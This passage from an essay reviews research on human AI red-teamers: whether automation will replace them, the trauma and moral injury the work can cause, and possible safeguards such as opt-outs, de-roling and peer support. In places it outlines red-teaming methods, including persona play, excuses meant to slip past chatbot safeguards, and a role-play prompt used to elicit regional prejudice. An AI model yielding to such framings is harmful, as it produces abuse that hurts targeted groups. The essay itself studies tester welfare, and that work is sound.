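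Excluding two pilot interviews, Ren and colleagues report that 11 of 15 testers in China had high hopes for automation but avoided relying on the available software, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One team did use ChatGPT to write many versions of a piece of misinformation, and the team then began to lead in the exercises against a larger blue team.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts at a set of hacking challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that called for systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. Challenges with definite solutions are more like the fake credit card number than the ethnic joke, so the result is little evidence about harms on which people disagree.

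Models have improved greatly since these studies, and some of the testers' complaints are probably out of date. But recruiters still wanted people in 2026. In January, Mercor advertised for testers who could find what automated tests miss. In August, it advertised tasks that each take one or two days of concentrated work, looking for places where a model seems competent but is "quietly wrong". OpenAI also had thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The firings in the title suggest that the company was paying specifically for human input, though this is again evidence about related data work.

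Researchers have not settled how to divide the work either. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues organized a workshop on the tension between testing at scale and protecting human expertise (*Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a hybrid in the magazine *Interactions*. They would use software to make testers more skilled, for example by generating variations on an expert's prompt or by training newcomers on material that becomes harsher in stages. Testers would keep control over the judgments that require their knowledge, and some tests would remain specific to one community or product even if nobody could repeat them at scale. They base this proposal on their research with content moderators. In content moderation, automated filters sometimes flagged harmless posts about LGBTQ+ topics, which could give moderators more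 to review. Zhang and colleagues report no trial of the hybrid in red-teaming.

None of this shows that companies will need as many testers as before. Suppose ten people can test 20 products a year by hand, and new software lets each of them test four times as many. The company would then need five people to test 40 products a year, or twenty to test 160. The software requires human judgment in both cases, but at 40 products half the team would lose their jobs.

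The essay does not estimate either quantity, and neither do the studies of automation. The Covalen layoffs are at least a warning. One employee told WIRED that the annotators were in effect training the AI to take over their jobs, and a former annotator said much the same in the Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online*. Their statements do not prove that automation caused the cuts.

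If it did, the losses would fall unevenly. The recruiters who offered $60 an hour or more in the summer of 2026 wanted degrees and professional experience, while the workers at risk in Dublin combined writing adversarial prompts with more routine checking. Gillespie, Shaw, Gray and Suh warn that automation may make the remaining human work even less visible. It could also leave the better-paid specialists as the red-teamers the public sees, while companies keep using cheaper contractors under other job titles.

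## What the work does to red-teamers, and what protects them

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot would help a teenager bully a classmate because of her race. Gillespie and colleagues break a job like this into three steps. The red-teamer takes on the bully's persona, devises a way to get the chatbot to cooperate, and judges how harmful its answers are.

Each step carries its own risk. To play the bully convincingly, she may spend hours on racist forums learning how people there write. To plan the attack, she has to think up cruel requests and excuses that might get them past the chatbot's safeguards. To judge the answers, she has to read them closely, including the parts most people would skip.

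### Seeing harm and acting it out

Reading the forums and the answers exposes her to disturbing material, much as moderation does. Repeated exposure can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include unwanted memories, avoidance of anything that might trigger them, and constant alertness. Secondary traumatic stress has similar symptoms and comes from exposure to other people's suffering.

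Playing a bully to test a chatbot can also cause a red-teamer moral injury, even if the chatbot refuses every request. Moral injury is distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral code. The red-teamer knows that the classmate being bullied is invented and that the test may protect real children, but she still has to write the requests. Gillespie and colleagues add that people who regularly break rules for a good cause risk a "loss of self", a problem sometimes seen in undercover police officers.

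A safeguard against one of these harms may do nothing about the other. Blurring a violent image makes it easier to look at, but it does not help a tester who feels guilty about having asked for it.

Testers who are good at the job also see more of the worst material, because a prompt that works produces abuse for the tester to read, while one that fails produces only a refusal. After a success, the tester's job is to look for something worse. The essay quotes a motto, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work," which Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong proposed in the *Boston Globe* in 2024 after doing this work themselves.

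Some red-teaming carries neither risk. Someone who coaxes a fake credit card number out of a chatbot sees nothing upsetting. A tester who plays a dieter with a history of eating disorders may read dangerous advice, but she does not have to act as an abuser. The essay does not estimate how much of the work is harmful to testers.

### Before and after a single session

The most direct measurements come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, a South Korean study in which Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to attack chatbots using a prejudice they had faced themselves. All were students or graduates of universities outside Seoul. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory word, and often assume that their graduates are less able.

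Participants had 45 minutes to make ChatGPT or a similar model express the prejudice. One told the model to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a *jibangdae* and then gossips about him to a friend. Participants made 82 attacks and rated the results themselves. They counted 52 as successes and 16 as failures, and could not decide about the other 14.

Participants also filled in questionnaires immediately before and after the task. Distress rose (effect size 1.08), as did negative emotion (1.00) and awareness of being stigmatized (0.71). Participants' regard for their own group fell (0.47). Their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly.

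The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. It measures how consistent the change was, not how bad people felt. If everyone's distress had risen by four to six points on the 100-point scale, the effect size would have been very large even though the harm was slight.

In the interviews, one participant said that when the AI insulted her group, it felt as though "the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from what people write. Another hesitated to write discriminatory prompts because they conflicted with her values, and felt guilty about presenting other people's experiences as her own. A man whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed, because he had kept trying to make the chatbot agree that he was inferior.

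Successful attacks had mixed emotional effects. One woman's attack worked so well that it made her angry, and another felt more relief when the model refused than when it gave in. But Kim and colleagues report that worse feelings correlated with frustration and effort, not with the number of successful attacks.

Five participants reacted in ways that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. The participants' reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a sense that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many said they felt proud or better able to protect others from biased AI. The same person could be hurt by an answer and proud of having exposed it, so a participant's enthusiasm is poor evidence that the task did her no harm.

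The study had no comparison group, so the rise in distress might have come from the prejudice, from reading any harmful text, or partly from 45 minutes of demanding work. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the results may understate the risk at a public event without screening. The results may overstate the risk for testers who attack prejudices against other groups. The researchers did not follow participants over the long term, and one session is weak evidence of the effects of doing the job for a year.

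### People who do it for a living

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied people who handle harmful content at work. They surveyed 67 moderators, data labelers and red-teamers and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, and later discussed their findings with 14 content workers in two workshops. Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming.

Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with the material, or more hours at a stretch, tended to sleep worse. Most respondents handled content for 30 to 40 hours a week, but the median for red-teamers was 15. Four of the nine red-teamers also moderated and labeled content, so it is hard to tell which activity caused any symptoms they had.

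Some of the interviews support the essay's account of moral injury. One tester had to become immersed in white supremacist blogs and bring the language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. This is an interpretation of what a few people told them, and they did not measure skill or compare it with distress.

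Workshop participants gave the idea less support. When they voted on eleven problems the researchers had identified, moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. But only one participant listed AI testing as a role. The others were mostly moderators, annotators and designers, who have less reason to play an abuser, so the vote is weak evidence about red-teamers either way.

Gillespie and colleagues cite this study as their evidence for moral injury. Gray and Suh worked on both papers, and Suh also worked with Pendse and colleagues on a third paper, which cites the other two. The three papers therefore provide less independent support than they might appear to. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge, as a counterexample, that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positive about their red-teaming tasks.

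### Evidence from other jobs

There is more research on moderators. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labelers and technical support workers. Three of the moderators had a current mood disorder, such as depression, and none of the other workers did. The researchers also surveyed 166 moderators abroad, and nearly half scored above the cutoff for probable depression. Because the researchers assessed nobody before the job began, some of these people may already have had problems.

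How many hours a day moderators spent on distressing content did not predict their symptoms. Most spent about four hours or less on it, possibly because employers had set limits, so longer hours might still do harm. Moderators who thought their workplace cared less about their well-being tended to be more depressed. This fits the essay's view that working conditions matter as well as the content, although depressed people may also judge their workplace more harshly.

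The same study shows how much the results depend on the method. A questionnaire indicated probable PTSD in five of the 19 American moderators, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, distinguish clinical measures, which help decide whether a particular person has a recognized condition, from research measures, such as burnout questionnaires, which are designed to study a workplace or an occupation. A high score on a research measure is not a diagnosis.

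Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that had tested measures in related jobs and found 12 that researchers could adapt to content review. Few of those tests took place in the regions where much of content review is done, so a questionnaire that works well for nurses in Ohio could give misleading results for an annotator in Nairobi.

Gonzalez and Matias define content review as classifying material without being able to interact with the situation that produced it. A red-teamer, however, helps produce the material, so a questionnaire designed for moderators might detect her nightmares but not her guilt about her part in it.

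Pendse and colleagues use evidence from war veterans to argue that taking part does harm of its own. Veterans who killed people have more symptoms of PTSD than those who did not, even when researchers account for how much violence each group saw. Red-teamers kill nobody, and they know they are talking to software. To address this difference, Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants' bodies showed stress even though they knew she was not real.

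The stress was weaker when people could communicate with the character only by text, the version closest to typing prompts into a chatbot. The experiment makes it plausible that playing an abuser is stressful at the time, but it does not show that the stress lasts or resembles what soldiers experience.

### What might protect testers

Warnings let people decide whether to do the work, though they are of limited use to a contractor who cannot afford to turn the job down. Several people interviewed for *AURA* wanted better warnings, and a workshop participant called their own team's job description "absurdly vague". Kim and colleagues warned applicants in the advertisement and again before the session.

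Opt-outs can prevent both kinds of harm, since a tester who skips a topic neither reads the material nor plays the role. In the Korean study, participants could stop at any time and keep their full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. An opt-out protects testers less when using it lowers their pay, as it may for contractors whose pay depends partly on how sensitive the material is.

Breaks and time limits reduce exposure, but the evidence for them is mixed. Longer stretches were associated with worse sleep in *AURA*, while daily hours did not predict symptoms among Gauthier's moderators. *Behind the screen*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), nonetheless includes limited exposure and adequate breaks among its suggestions for content reviewers. Production targets can undermine these measures. One workshop participant expected to skip events that would help their career because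 attending would reduce the production hours their employer counted. Automation could also reduce exposure, but Pendse and colleagues warn that it might leave people with only the most disturbing cases.

None of this directly addresses guilt about playing an abuser. For that, Pendse and colleagues borrow a practice from actors, some of whom have nightmares about their characters' traumas or confuse a character's thoughts with their own. Actors use "de-roling", exercises for leaving a part behind, and then talk with colleagues about how it felt. A red-teamer could imagine the bully as a separate person, or use a different username and chat program for attacks than for ordinary work.

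Having somebody else write the prompts can also create distance. A tester interviewed for *AURA* liked working from a prepared list because it let them think, "I didn't come up with this". But the test may be less thorough, since a list covers only what its writers thought of. Kim's participants also had prompt templates, but they adapted these using their own experiences of discrimination, and their distress still rose.

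Therapists who treat trauma can become exhausted by a stream of similar cases and lose their sense of purpose. Pendse and colleagues draw on these therapists' remedies to suggest varying red-teamers' assignments and reminding them that their work contributes to a larger effort. They also suggest telling red-teamers which safety features resulted from their findings. This would help only at companies that act on those findings.

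Conflict photographers learn to recognize their own warning signs, such as heavier drinking, tearfulness, nausea or doubts about the point of journalism. When the signs appear, they cut back on distressing images. Some also use a small ritual before they look, such as imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen. Red-teamers could watch for warning signs and use similar rituals without an employer's permission, but they may need permission to cut back.

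An employer could also watch for warning signs by asking testers about their mood or tracking how fast they work. This might catch problems early, but workers have reason to distrust it if the data could affect their next contract. The employer has reason to avoid it too, because proof that the work harms people increases its legal risk. Gauthier and colleagues suggest giving such feedback to moderators without sharing it with the employer.

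Counseling can help with both trauma and guilt if people use it. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 72 percent of all respondents. One tester did not feel affected enough to go, and another said well-being sessions "are not for vendors". In other studies, some moderators feared that counselors would report them to their employer, or that describing the material would traumatize the counselor.

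These barriers are why Gillespie and colleagues object when organizers call an event safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, as happened after DEF CON. Volunteers may not have known about the therapists, may have been embarrassed to be seen with one, or may have felt worse only after they got home. A lack of reports is also hard to interpret in Kim's study, where five people had reactions serious enough for the researchers to recommend support, yet no participant reported sustained distress afterwards. All five may have recovered quickly, or some may have preferred not to say that they hadn't.

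If volunteers at a red-teaming event don't use the therapists available, that doesn't show whether they needed help. Organizers could find out by sending them a short anonymous questionnaire before the event, just after it and a month later.

The evidence for support from colleagues is somewhat better, though it again comes from moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite a study by Spence and colleagues in which moderators who talked to their coworkers were less distressed. Moderators who had mental health services available were also less distressed, but using the services made no significant difference. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counseling, so this doesn't show that counseling fails. Among the moderators Gauthier and colleagues surveyed abroad, those who had told more people about their job had fewer symptoms, although people who feel well may find it easier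 to talk.

The research described here has not properly tested any of these safeguards with red-teamers. Zhang and colleagues discussed their recommendations with workers but did not try them in an organization, and Pendse and colleagues propose theirs by analogy. Kim and colleagues used warnings, screening, monitoring, a breathing exercise and a debriefing together, so they cannot say which helped. They also gave the second questionnaire before the breathing exercise and the debriefing, so they did not measure whether either brought distress back down.

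Peer support would be among the cheapest safeguards to test, but secrecy and short contracts make it hard to arrange. A tester who works alone at home for six weeks may have no colleagues to confide in and may not want to burden family. Pendse and colleagues point out that a non-disclosure agreement covering a model's faults may not cover a tester's feelings about them, so testers from different companies could perhaps meet to talk. They suggest a professional body modeled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Such a body could organize these meetings and bargain for time to recover after a session.
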